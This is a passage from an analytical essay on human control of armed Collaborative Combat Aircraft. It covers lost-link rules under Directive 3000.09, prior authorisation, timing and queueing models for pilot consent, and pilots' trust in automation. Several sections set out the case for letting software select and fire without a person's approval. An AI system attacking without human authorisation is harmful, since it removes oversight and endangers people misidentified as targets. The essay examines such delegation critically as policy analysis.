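Under Directive 3000.09, a CCA that chose those three targets itself and fired because nobody objected would be an autonomous weapon, since no operator had selected them. The default setting therefore determines whether the aircraft may need senior review. Somebody in the program has to notice this, because a programmer may see the default as just one line in a settings file.

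Some defaults transfer authority to the software without changing the weapon's category. A pilot might select a target, and the CCA then flies two minutes to a firing position and requests confirmation. If it fires without an answer, it still counts as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target. But the software has determined that the pilot's earlier consent still applies.

Designers also make smaller choices about the interface, such as whether "approve" is already highlighted, whether one approval covers a second missile, and whether a refused request returns every ten seconds until the pilot approves it. The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that gives clear feedback on the system's status, but it does not specify whether a pilot's failure to respond counts as approval or refusal.

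A default of "continue" is defensible when an enemy missile is about to hit a crewed fighter and the CCA could stop it, because waiting for an answer could kill the pilot. For an attack on a distant aircraft, "no answer means no" usually means only a missed opportunity, which the Air Force should be able to accept from an aircraft it is willing to lose. Commanders could set the default for each situation in their special instructions, instead of leaving an engineer to choose one for all of them. The CCA should also record silence separately from approval, or investigators might blame the pilot for a decision the pilot never made.

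### When the link fails

Remotely piloted aircraft such as the Reaper depend on continuous links, which an enemy can jam. A pilot flying near a CCA can control it by direct radio link and respond faster than a distant crew working through satellites, but Air & Space Forces Magazine warns that even direct links may be degraded or unavailable in a contested area.

A link can also fail in one direction. The CCA's request may reach the pilot while the answer is lost, or the CCA may receive an approval while its acknowledgement is lost. In the second case, the pilot does not know whether the CCA is about to fire. Asking for another acknowledgement doesn't solve this, because that message can also be lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem and have proved that no fixed exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree. Engineers therefore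 have to choose which mistake the system will make when the two sides disagree. With weapons, it is usually safer for the pilot to think that the CCA will fire when it won't than to think that it won't fire when it will.

When older uncrewed aircraft lose contact, they follow a fixed set of actions that people approved in advance, according to Search. The Air Force has not published equivalent instructions for armed CCAs, which have four main options when they lose contact.

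**Returning home** is the easiest behaviour to predict, and it takes the missiles away from the fight. But an enemy could then remove a whole group of CCAs with a jammer. An aircraft flying home without a working link could also look like an attacker to friendly air defences.

A CCA that loses its link can stay but hold fire. It can still search for targets, act as a decoy and try to restore contact. Jamming still stops it from shooting, but the enemy gains less than if the aircraft left.

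Some weapons can already continue an attack on an approved target after the link fails. Tan notes that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could pursue a selected target without a link. The Ukrainian drones that attacked Russian airfields in June 2025 could also adjust their flight and prioritise targets after losing contact, although operators had selected the final target groups. Jamming the link to such a weapon does not protect the target and can prevent the operator from calling off the attack.

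A CCA acting under **prior authorisation** may attack anything that fits a description its commander approved before the link failed. Jamming is least effective against this option, but the software has to make the most decisions alone.

Suppliers advertise that their software can work without a link. In *Beyond the Airframe*, written for Shield AI, Bradley (2026) says that Hivemind understands a commander's intent and carries it out when "the datalink goes dark". Carrying out that intent could mean finishing a search, avoiding a missile or firing one. The claim can be true even if the Air Force requires every disconnected CCA to hold fire.

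Some military thinkers want crewed aircraft to depend less on distant headquarters too. A concept published in Air & Space Forces Magazine would have advanced fighters operate without long-distance two-way communications or centralised control. This would suit CCAs if a pilot flying nearby had been given engagement authority before takeoff. If a distant commander kept that authority, a working link between the pilot and the CCA would not be enough to permit an attack.

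### The lost-link rule that the Pentagon dropped

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, explicitly addressed lost links for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. It required them to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage any target that had not been "previously selected by an authorized human operator". Under this rule, a CCA could have continued an attack that a pilot had approved, but it could not have selected and engaged a new target.

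The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits that sentence but still requires a weapon to break off or get more operator input if it cannot stay within its intended limits. A CCA without a link cannot get more input, so it must break off if it cannot stay within those limits. If it can, losing the link does not by itself require it to stop.

The change is smaller than it appears, because the old rule was a condition for avoiding senior review, and officials could still approve a weapon that did not meet it. Under the current text, a CCA that could choose new targets after losing its link would also need senior review, unless an exemption applied. The 2023 text also dropped the word "human" before "operator", but Human Rights Watch points out that the text defines an operator as a person.

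The old rule did more to prevent accidents. It required engineers to design specifically for a lost link, and testers could check the result by cutting the link and presenting a new target. A CCA that confused approved targets with others after losing the fighter's radar data could still count as a semi-autonomous weapon, because the definition depends on what designers intend. Engineers must still minimise such failures, and the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among their causes, but it no longer states what the weapon must do when they occur.

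According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft defence act would require manual control and enough monitoring data for the people in charge. Jamming the link blocks both the data and a pilot's commands, so a fail-safe has to work aboard the aircraft without receiving a message. Restoring the 2012 sentence would be a simple way to require such a fail-safe.

### Permission given in advance

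Prior authorisation is still a human decision. A commander considers the available intelligence, decides that force is justified within certain limits, and can be held accountable for that choice. Pilots already make a short version of this decision when they fire an AIM-120 and turn away before it reaches its target. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues for building human guidance into algorithms early, so that people's choices limit the machine's decisions.

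Deciding before takeoff also gives a commander time to consult a lawyer, check the routes of friendly aircraft and question the intelligence, which a pilot in combat may be unable to do. But the commander relies on a forecast, while the pilot can see at least part of what is happening. The Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025) describes CCAs as a way to give pilots extra seconds before they decide whether to strike, but those seconds don't help the pilot if a commander has already authorised the attack.

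How much a forecast can miss depends on how it describes the target. An approved formation may scatter before the weapons arrive, as in Tan's example of a drone swarm sent against tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The problem is worse with aircraft, because one flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 300 kilometres in those 20 minutes. A box on the map large enough to contain the approved aircraft would probably contain many others.

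Orders to defend a place can be just as broad. ASDNews' *Navy Demos AI-Enabled Autonomy* (2026) describes a US Navy test on 11 December 2025 in which a simulated F/A-18 directed two real target drones, flown by Hivemind, to defend patrol locations against simulated enemy aircraft. If the software needs permission for each shot, such an order only assigns a task. Otherwise, it authorises attacks on aircraft that may not have taken off when the pilot gave the order.

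A commander can reduce the risk by allowing only one missile, for a few minutes, in airspace where no airliners fly. The software can also cancel the permission when a target turns away or a friendly aircraft comes near, if someone anticipated that condition and the sensors can detect it. But radar cannot detect every relevant change. The law of war requires attackers to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Headquarters may learn that an aircraft is carrying wounded soldiers, or that its pilot is defecting, and have no way to tell the CCA. If two governments agree to a ceasefire at noon, a CCA that lost its link at 11:50 with permission to attack until 12:30 could fire the first shot after the ceasefire begins.

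## Is there time for a person to decide?

The usual argument for giving a CCA advance permission to engage is that air combat moves too fast for it to ask a person first. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success* reports that Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that a force with a human in the loop will lose, and that people can supervise the software but cannot intervene without losing. Whether air combat is too fast for that depends mostly on how far apart the aircraft are when the fight begins and how many CCAs are sending requests to the same pilot.

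### A fight that starts 60 kilometres apart

Suppose a CCA and an enemy fighter fly straight at each other, each at 300 metres per second, roughly the speed of sound at high altitude. They close at 600 metres per second, so from 60 kilometres apart they meet in 100 seconds. The CCA has to fire well before then. If it must fire while they are still 20 kilometres apart, it has 67 seconds.

| Step | Assumed time |
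|---|---|
| Identify the target | 20 seconds |
| Send the request to the pilot | 1 second |
| Pilot notices the request | 5 seconds |
| Pilot decides | 12 seconds |
| Send the answer back | 1 second |
| Check the consent and launch | 5 seconds |
| Total | 44 seconds |

On these assumptions, the pilot can consent with 23 seconds to spare. The times are illustrative because the Air Force has not released measured ones, though it probably has some. In the U.S. Air Force's *CCA Background Briefing Transcript* (2022), Major General Jobe told reporters that F-22 and F-35 pilots and E-7 controllers had already directed simulated CCAs through air-to-air intercepts, including missile shots.

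Small changes can use up the margin. If both aircraft fly at 450 metres per second, the CCA has only 44 seconds, which leaves no margin. If identification takes 40 seconds instead of 20, the margin falls to 3 seconds, and removing the pilot would not speed up that step.

The messages and the pilot's response take up 19 of the 44 seconds, and the aircraft close by about 11 kilometres in those 19 seconds. Waiting for consent therefore makes the CCA lose its shot only if the fight starts at a range between about 35 and 46 kilometres. The pilot has time to answer at longer ranges, and even a CCA acting alone would miss the deadline at shorter ones. Other assumptions would move this band, but its width depends only on the closing speed and the time it takes to ask the pilot and get an answer.

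An enemy whose aircraft fire without asking a person could still use those 19 seconds to shoot first. But asking delays a shot only if the answer arrives after the target has come within missile range. A CCA can avoid that delay by sending its request earlier, though the consent will then be older when it fires.

### Close fights and incoming missiles

| Situation | Time available | Is there time to ask? |
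|---|---|---|
| Fighter first tracked at 100 km | 133 seconds | Yes, with 89 seconds to spare |
| Fighter first tracked at 60 km | 67 seconds | Yes, with 23 seconds to spare |
| Fighter first tracked at 40 km | 33 seconds | No, though a CCA acting alone would have 8 seconds to spare |
| Fighter 5 km away, head-on | 8 seconds until they pass | Only if the pilot approved the target earlier |
| Missile 15 km away, closing at 1,500 metres per second | 10 seconds | No |

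In a close, turning fight, a chance to fire may last only a second or two, so nobody could approve each shot. The pilot could still approve the target before the aircraft got that close and let the CCA choose when to launch. Under Directive 3000.09, this would be a semi-autonomous attack. It would also be risky, because the CCA could easily confuse aircraft whose paths keep crossing.

Missile defence is the best case for letting the aircraft act alone, because the missile in the table arrives in 10 seconds and asking a person takes 19. Much of a CCA's self-protection, such as turning hard, releasing decoys or jamming the missile's radar, needs no release consent. If a CCA carried a weapon that could shoot missiles down, a commander could authorise its use before takeoff. The software would have to distinguish enemy missiles from friendly ones, but a mistake would be much less likely to kill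 someone than a mistaken shot at an aircraft. These arguments do not justify letting a CCA attack a crewed fighter 60 kilometres away without asking a person.

### From dogfights to longer ranges

Researchers began with close-range combat. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, had an AI agent fly dogfights in the X-62A, a modified F-16. AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. Kendall flew in the AI-controlled F-16 and thought the AI was as good as the experienced pilot in the other aircraft. He said that whenever the F-16 reached the 10,000-foot safety floor, it climbed back up and resumed the manoeuvre.

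In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the regular fleet. Engineers had added a kit that automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and a pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. The agency will use these jets in the Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) program, which focuses on combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft. Testing should grow from one aircraft to several over the next 12 to 24 months, according to Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat*. DARPA expects the work to help pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft, including CCAs.

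In a dogfight, the agent knows which aircraft it is fighting and has to outfly it, but beyond visual range it has to work from uncertain tracks, divide targets among several aircraft and judge when a missile is worth firing. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the program until July, said AI could help people handle this complexity, but that "many hard questions remain" about how well it would perform and whether people could trust it.

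Kendall's argument from speed is weakest at these ranges, where there is the most time to ask a person. A better argument for using AI here is that the pilot has too much to do. An agent that positions the aircraft and allocates the missiles could give the pilot more time to judge whether the target is an enemy. DARPA calls its current flights "human-on-the-loop", but the term means only that a pilot can take back the controls.

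### How many aircraft can one pilot direct?

The timeline assumed that the pilot had one request to deal with. Robotics researchers have a simple way to estimate how many machines a person can manage. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to give it new instructions. The estimate, called fan-out, is:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

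If a CCA can work alone for 48 seconds and then needs 12 seconds of the pilot's attention, the fan-out is 48 ÷ 12 + 1, or five aircraft. The pilot attends to the other four in turn while the first works alone, then returns to the first just as it needs help. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich express the same idea as the share of a person's attention that a robot demands, which in this example is a fifth for each CCA.

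Designers can raise the estimate by making the aircraft more independent or the interaction shorter. Doubling the neglect time to 96 seconds gives a fan-out of nine, and so does halving the interaction time to 6 seconds. Longer neglect time could come from software that flies and searches well by itself. But when a CCA requests permission to fire, shorter interaction time might mean that the pilot looks at less evidence before approving an attack.

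Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses a related measure, activity time, which is how long a robot acts effectively on one command. Both measures depend on the interface as well as the robot. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used neglect tolerance to measure the robot and interface together.

Fan-out is an upper limit because it allows no time for switching between aircraft or for handling two requests that arrive at once. Crandall and Cummings (2007) also assumed that the robots in their study performed independent tasks, whereas the tasks of CCAs in one fight affect each other. If one fires at a target, the others may need to choose different targets, so a single answer from the pilot can make three other requests out of date. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) present a model that they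 found more accurate than earlier ones, and their subtitle cites "the human element" as a limit on how far such teams can grow.

### When requests have to wait

Requests do not arrive in neat turns, so some of them wait while the pilot deals with others. Suppose each CCA sends one request a minute on average, at random moments, and the pilot takes an average of 12 seconds to answer. The pilot can then answer five requests a minute. The standard formula for a queue with one server gives the mean delay in minutes, including the time the pilot spends on the answer:

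mean delay = 1 ÷ (requests the pilot can answer per minute − requests that arrive per minute)

For three CCAs this is 1 ÷ (5 − 3), or half a minute. With five, requests arrive as fast as the pilot can answer them, so the pilot never clears the backlog that forms whenever several arrive at once.

| CCAs | Share of the pilot's time needed | Mean delay if requests keep coming | Mean delay if each CCA waits for its answer |
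|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 20 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 60% | 30 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 4 | 80% | 60 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 5 | 100% | The queue never clears | 27 seconds |
| 8 | 160% | The queue never clears | 51 seconds |

The last column comes from a version of the model in which a CCA with an unanswered request sends no others, and after each answer works alone for an average of 48 seconds. This limits the queue to the number of aircraft, but with eight aircraft, each CCA still spends more time waiting than working. The standard formula fits better if a CCA can track several targets and send a request about each.

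Both versions assume that answer times vary randomly, that the pilot takes requests in order, and that the averages have had time to settle. A fight lasting 100 seconds is too short for that. They also assume that the pilot has nothing else to do, which is false of someone flying a fighter. Major Search estimates that a pilot at maximum speed might manage one command in five minutes. At that rate, requests from even a single CCA would arrive faster than the pilot could answer them. Requests would probably also come in bursts, because one enemy formation would trigger several at once. If four arrive together, the pilot answers the last one after 48 seconds.

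In the 60-kilometre engagement, these delays, calculated with the standard formula, cut the spare time from 23 seconds to about 15 with two CCAs and about 5 with three. With four, the average answer comes 25 seconds too late. The software could put the most urgent request first, but it would then also determine which targets the pilot considered and which requests expired before the pilot saw them.

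### Experiments and flight tests

Laboratory studies suggest roughly when people begin to struggle. *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, describes a test of 42 US Navy personnel. Each participant monitored 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. Performance and situational awareness dropped significantly with 16 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance tends to suffer once people are busy more than about 70% of the time. In the queue example, a pilot passes that level between three and four CCAs, even without counting the work of flying.

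The participants in the sixteen-missile study sat at a console and the missiles needed little from them, so the result may not apply to a plan with eight CCAs. In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2005), Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Dervon Chang studied a more demanding task. They had 36 licensed pilots fly simulated missions with one or two uncrewed aircraft. The pilots navigated, searched for targets and watched for system faults. Spoken or audible alerts and an autopilot both improved performance. The autopilot did not search for targets, but it helped pilots find them, apparently by freeing their attention.

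In a 2002 experiment by Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper, twelve people supervised one, two or four simulated aircraft looking for targets. They either controlled the aircraft by hand, approved each action the software proposed, or let the software act unless they objected. Approving each action had clear performance advantages over both alternatives, which is evidence that taking the person out of the decision does not always make a team more effective. But the study was small, its task was slower than air combat, and no participant was flying a fighter or under attack.

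In the 2025 exercise at Eglin, F-16C and F-15E pilots each directed two XQ-58As, which was closer to the real job. Hodges (2025) writes in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* that the flight reduced pilots' workload and improved their awareness, but gives no measurements of either. The F-15E's second crew member could have shared the work, while the F-16C pilot was presumably alone. A useful report would compare the two cockpits and record how long pilots took to answer each request, how many they missed, and how well they flew their own aircraft in the meantime.

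The Navy has tried larger groups in simulation, where F-35 pilots used a tablet to control several CCAs, according to NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics*. Simulation is a safe way to find out how many CCAs a pilot can control before starting to miss requests.

### From two aircraft to eight

Officials have raised the number of CCAs they expect each pilot to direct. The 2023 purchase plan was based on two per fighter. In September 2024, Kendall said he had started with a range of three to five and that the Air Force was now discussing "bigger numbers than that" (Rosenberg 2024, *AFA 2024*). But in March 2023, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that General Mark Kelly, then head of Air Combat Command, wanted pilots to learn to work with one CCA before taking on two or more.

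In January 2025 Kunkel, by then a major general, said the workable ratios had turned out larger than expected. He attributed this to fairly simple algorithms, with "a little bit of AI sprinkled in", that had reduced pilots' workload (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*). The exact numbers were classified. Lockheed Martin's chief executive said on the same day that an F-35 could already control eight drones, though the company sells the F-35 and has a reason to promote it. A 2022 paper from the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, had recommended six or seven. CSIS imagines ten fighters flying with 100 CCAs.

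Trevithick writes that it is not clear how many aircraft the Air Force now expects one person to manage, and lists proposals from 3:1 to 8:1. Publicly reported flights have involved far lower ratios. An F-22 pilot first directed a CCA in October 2026, and controlled only one, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026).

How many CCAs one pilot can supervise depends on the task. Sending eight aircraft to patrol eight areas might take a pilot a minute and then require no attention for half an hour, but judging eight proposed attacks would be more demanding. In the queue example, eight CCAs that each sent a request every minute would need 96 seconds of the pilot's attention in every 60. If each sent one every four minutes, they would need 24 seconds in every 60, and the mean delay would fall to 20 seconds. The Air Force could make a high ratio of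 CCAs to pilots workable by keeping requests rare, but it has not said how often it expects a CCA to send one.

In December 2026, Lieutenant General Cropsey warned that a "massive cognitive load" already overwhelms operators, before CCAs add to it, which suggests that the problem is still open. He wants a solution like a smartphone, which is complex inside but simple to use. He wants operators to have few decisions to make, and the choice of what to shoot to be largely intuitive in the middle of a battle.

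A simple display would help a pilot who has 12 seconds, but software or a designer has to decide what to leave out, and the missing detail may be the one that shows the target is friendly. Cantwell reports that pilots at first wanted full detail and control, then less data as their confidence grew. Showing less data shortens interaction time and raises the fan-out, whether or not their confidence is justified.

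### The case for delegating more

The most careful version of the argument from speed applies only to some decisions. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* accepts that people add value in planning, intelligence and most other military work. But it argues that in a few settings the difference in speed between attack and defence decides the outcome, and that an opponent who removes the human step there will act faster than a force that keeps it. Defence against incoming missiles is a clear example.

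Some countries may well stop requiring human permission for ordinary air combat too. According to The Strategist's *Not today, but soon* (2026), Baykar intends the Kizilelma to eventually patrol and intercept by itself in designated airspace, which may mean zones where anything in the air is an allowable target. The article predicts that European countries will keep requiring human permission, at least for now, and that some buyers of the Kizilelma will be less strict.

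Jamming strengthens the case for delegation, because it can prevent a CCA from getting consent at all. Kunkel proposes keeping a crewed aircraft near the CCAs, which he thinks makes the enemy less likely to cut them off. He said fully autonomous drones would not comply with "the American way of war".

Kendall now argues from accuracy as well as speed. In July 2026, he said the military should "let the AI do it" once it is confident that AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill. Software doesn't get tired or frightened. He would want AI to outperform people at their best, and he would use intensive simulation to find out whether operators' interventions were necessary, according to Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026).

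Kendall's examples do not show that the software would make fewer mistaken attacks than a person. If it did, requiring a person's approval would lead to avoidable deaths. The F-16 flight tested flying, and he only imagined AI shooting perfectly at pop-up targets on a rifle range. The hard part in the air is establishing whether an unknown aircraft is an enemy, and skill at dogfighting is not evidence that the software can do that.

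*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), grants that autonomy has military value but warns that having little time to decide turns supervision into rubber-stamping. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

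People who favour delegation can use the same point to argue that the military might as well admit that the software decides, since a pilot who has two seconds and approves everything adds delay and someone to blame but hardly any judgment. That argument holds only if the pilot can't have more than two seconds. In the 60-kilometre engagement the pilot had 12 seconds and could have taken 35. How much of that time the pilot gets depends largely on how commanders use the aircraft.

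### Ways to make time

Approving targets in groups saves the most time when enemies arrive together. A pilot who takes 20 seconds to judge and approve a flight of four aircraft saves 28 seconds over four separate 12-second decisions. But the pilot has to be confident that all four are hostile, and the approval becomes harder to apply if the formation scatters.

Commanders can also slow the fight down by having the CCA turn away. If it does so 60 kilometres from the enemy, flying at 300 metres per second, a turn at four times the force of gravity takes about 25 seconds to reverse its course, and the gap shrinks by about 7 kilometres. If the enemy follows at the same speed, the distance then stays constant and the pilot can take as long to decide as fuel allows. Turning away would be a poor choice if the enemy had already fired or if the CCA were protecting a tanker aircraft behind it. A CCA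 hunting enemy fighters over the sea would lose little more than a chance to attack.

Keeping the crewed fighter far from the threat can also give its pilot more time to decide. According to Rosenberg, the first CCAs are meant to send sensor data to a crewed fighter, whose pilot selects the targets, and then fire their own missiles while the fighter stays at a distance. A pilot who is not dodging missiles can decide faster and probably better, though a longer data link is easier to jam.

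If a controller on a radar aircraft shares the queue with the pilot, each request goes to whoever is free, and the mean delay with four CCAs drops from 60 seconds to about 14. With eight CCAs, the mean delay is about 33 seconds, whereas a single pilot would never catch up. Both people would need the authority to approve a shot and the same evidence about the target. Directing CCAs from a command centre, as CSIS suggests for some missions, would also take requests away from the pilot.

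Finally, the Air Force can limit what each CCA does. In a group of eight, two might carry missiles and the other six sensors, jammers or decoys. The pilot would then get requests to fire from only two aircraft and could leave the rest largely alone. The Air Force could also keep armed CCAs out of close fights unless a pilot has already approved a particular target. Both limits give up some firepower, and the pressure to drop them would grow if a war were going badly.

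## How well does pilots' trust match what the aircraft can do?

A pilot with 30 seconds to judge a shot may approve it in two because the software has been right every time so far. Another pilot may distrust the software, recheck everything and miss the chance to fire. Losey (2022), in *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*, reported that Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, warned that pilots might not fully trust CCAs unless the Air Force did more groundwork early. But full trust would be a mistake when the decision is whether to fire. Pilots' trust needs to match the software's reliability, which changes during a mission.

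In experiments, people usually notice when software is wrong more often than right. They are worse at noticing changes in its accuracy and at catching occasional mistakes by software that is usually right. A pilot who consents to a weapon release has to do both.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that researchers still use, defines trust as the attitude that a machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is behaviour, such as approving a shot the machine recommends. Trust and reliance often differ. A pilot may trust the software but have no time to use it, or doubt it and approve the shot anyway because checking would take too long.

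In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused a faulty navigation system, letting the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Workers in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers, which is an example of disuse. A pilot would misuse a CCA by approving its mistaken request to attack an airliner. Refusing a sound request and letting an enemy fire first would be disuse.

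Parasuraman and Riley also describe "abuse", in which designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest. One example would be a CCA that found, identified and chose the target, and left the pilot only a button to press.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See add two requirements. Trust should have good resolution, meaning that a large change in the machine's ability produces a large change in trust, and it should be specific to the function and the moment. A pilot might rightly trust a CCA to hold formation, doubt its ability to identify aircraft, and doubt that ability more once jamming starts.

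### Right on average, wrong in every situation

Suppose a CCA's software identifies aircraft correctly 95% of the time in clear conditions and 70% of the time under jamming. It makes four mistakes in 80 clear engagements and six in 20 jammed ones, so its overall accuracy is 90%.

A pilot who always assumes the software is right 90% of the time is correct on average, but trusts it slightly too little in clear conditions and too much under jamming. In clear conditions, this leads to some unnecessary checking. Under jamming, the pilot expects two mistakes in 20 engagements, but the software makes six. A pilot who knew that most of the mistakes came from the fifth of engagements under jamming could save the careful checks for them.

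How much a pilot should trust a "hostile" label also depends on what share of the aircraft in the area are hostile. Suppose 100 of 2,000 aircraft are hostile, and the software labels 95% of the hostile aircraft and 95% of the others correctly. It marks 95 of the hostile aircraft as hostile, but also 95 of the 1,900 others, so half of its "hostile" labels are wrong. If 1,000 of the 2,000 aircraft were hostile, 95% of those labels would be right.

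Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse of automation, and note that false alarms often occur because designers ignore how rare the danger is. Training with CCAs could cause the opposite problem, too much trust. On a practice range, a large share of the aircraft play the enemy, so a "hostile" label is usually right. A pilot who learned to rely on the label there would rely on it too much near a busy airline route, where few aircraft are hostile.

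### How researchers measure trust

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires and ratings | How much people say they trust the system | Whether they act on it, and whether the trust is deserved |
| Gaze | How often a pilot checks the automation | Why the pilot looked away, which could be trust or another task |
| Takeovers | When a pilot switches the automation off or overrules it | Doubts that the pilot did not act on, and takeovers for other reasons |
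| Agreement with right and wrong advice | Whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice | Why they did so. It also requires researchers to know the right answer |

Takeovers are especially easy to misread as a measure of trust. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI during its dogfights but never had to. That reflects well on the software's flying, but a pilot who trusted it too much would also have left it engaged, as would a wary pilot who saw no danger.

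The fourth measure comes closest to what release consent demands. A simple way to express it is:

discrimination = share of right advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted

Suppose pilots accept 80% of correct recommendations and 30% of wrong ones, a gap of 50 points. A new display raises these rates to 90% and 40%. Pilots now trust the software more, but they approve more bad shots as well as more good ones, and the gap is still 50 points. A display that led them to accept 85% of correct recommendations and 15% of wrong ones would widen it to 70. Researchers who measure only trust cannot distinguish between these two displays.

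### Pilots' trust in flight

DARPA's dogfighting program, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), aimed to train the software and to measure pilots' trust in it. Test pilots flew in an L-29 jet trainer at the University of Iowa, according to Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*. The software was meant to manoeuvre the aircraft while the person on board managed the battle.

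*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (2022), by Highland, Schnell and colleagues from the University of Iowa and Collins Aerospace, reports a study of nine pilots in live flight. In nine short combat scenarios, each pilot worked on a mission-management task while an autonomous agent flew their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded when pilots disengaged the agent, how often they looked up to check on it, and how hard they were working. They compared these measures with the pilots' own ratings of trust.

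Highland and colleagues showed that researchers can measure signs of trust during a dogfight, which had been in doubt, but left it to future work to determine whether the pilots trusted the agent too much, too little or about right. Their pilots could feel what the agent was doing because they were sitting in the aircraft it was flying, whereas a pilot in a separate fighter can't feel a CCA 50 kilometres away make a mistake.

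*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) describes a later experiment, partly funded by ACE, aimed at improving how pilots divide their attention. Pilots did combat tasks during live manoeuvres while simulated autonomous agents appeared to fly the aircraft. With an attention-calibration system switched on, pilots did the tasks better and with less effort, and they trusted the autonomy more. The better performance and lower effort are clear gains, but the added trust is a gain only if the pilots had trusted the autonomy too little before.

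The longest record of trust in flight comes from a much slower aircraft, a two-seat light aeroplane. The Canadian company Ribbit had fitted it with software that could taxi, take off, cruise and land. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 200 hours of tests between 2021 and 2023. Two test pilots and three engineers watched recordings of the tests and estimated how much they had trusted the software at each moment, and how much trust they had needed to let it continue.

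How much pilots trusted the software, and how much they needed to, changed with the phase of flight. During takeoff, a pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch. In cruise, the software flew more precisely and smoothly than the pilots, and their trust rose slowly. Landing required the most trust. During taxiing, a pilot sometimes took over despite the low risk because the software drove too gently. A researcher who counted takeovers would have mistaken this impatience for fear.

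The pilots also preferred to fly certain large, rapid oscillations themselves, although they knew the software could control them more precisely. Evidently, people can know how well a system performs and still trust it less than that performance warrants. But the case study involved only five people, who recalled their feelings afterwards, and most of its authors worked for the company that made the software. The participants also did not have to judge targets.

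### Four CCAs and a misleading confidence score

The experiment closest to a CCA pilot's job took place in an F-16 simulator. For *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) recruited 28 people, half of them military pilots with an average of about 1,600 flight hours. Each participant used a tablet in the cockpit to direct four simulated CCAs on missions against enemy air defences. Both researchers work for CAE, which paid for the study.

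In each mission, participants had to sort five radar signals into real targets and decoys. The software combined the CCAs' sensor data into a confidence score for each signal. Under the rules, a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could check the score by opening the data from individual CCAs. After each decision, they learned whether they had been right.

The researchers secretly varied the accuracy of the scores. All five were accurate in one mission and misleading in another. In a third, the first three were accurate and the last two misleading, and the fourth mission reversed this. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 as they flew. Their ratings averaged 3.82 in the two missions that began with accurate scores and 2.37 in the other two.

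Participants noticed bad recommendations and followed fewer of them. But they still identified fewer signals correctly in the missions with misleading scores, even though they could check the data themselves.

Trust also failed to follow changes in accuracy within a mission. It did not differ significantly between the mission with five accurate scores and the one in which the last two were misleading. Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchored trust. This is plausible, but the mission that started well also had three accurate scores, compared with two in the mission that started badly, so the experiment can't separate the effect of order from that of total accuracy. Either way, the participants' trust had poor resolution, which would be dangerous for a CCA pilot whose software works well until jamming starts.

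The pilots scored higher than the others on a questionnaire about trusting technology in general, but that does not mean they were careless. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency scale caught 53% of the automation's failures, while those who scored low caught 19%. In the simulator, trust ratings from a questionnaire after each mission were related to how accurately people identified the signals, but ratings given during the mission were not significantly related to accuracy.

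### Who follows bad advice?

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. To measure it, researchers need a task with a known answer and an adviser that is sometimes wrong.

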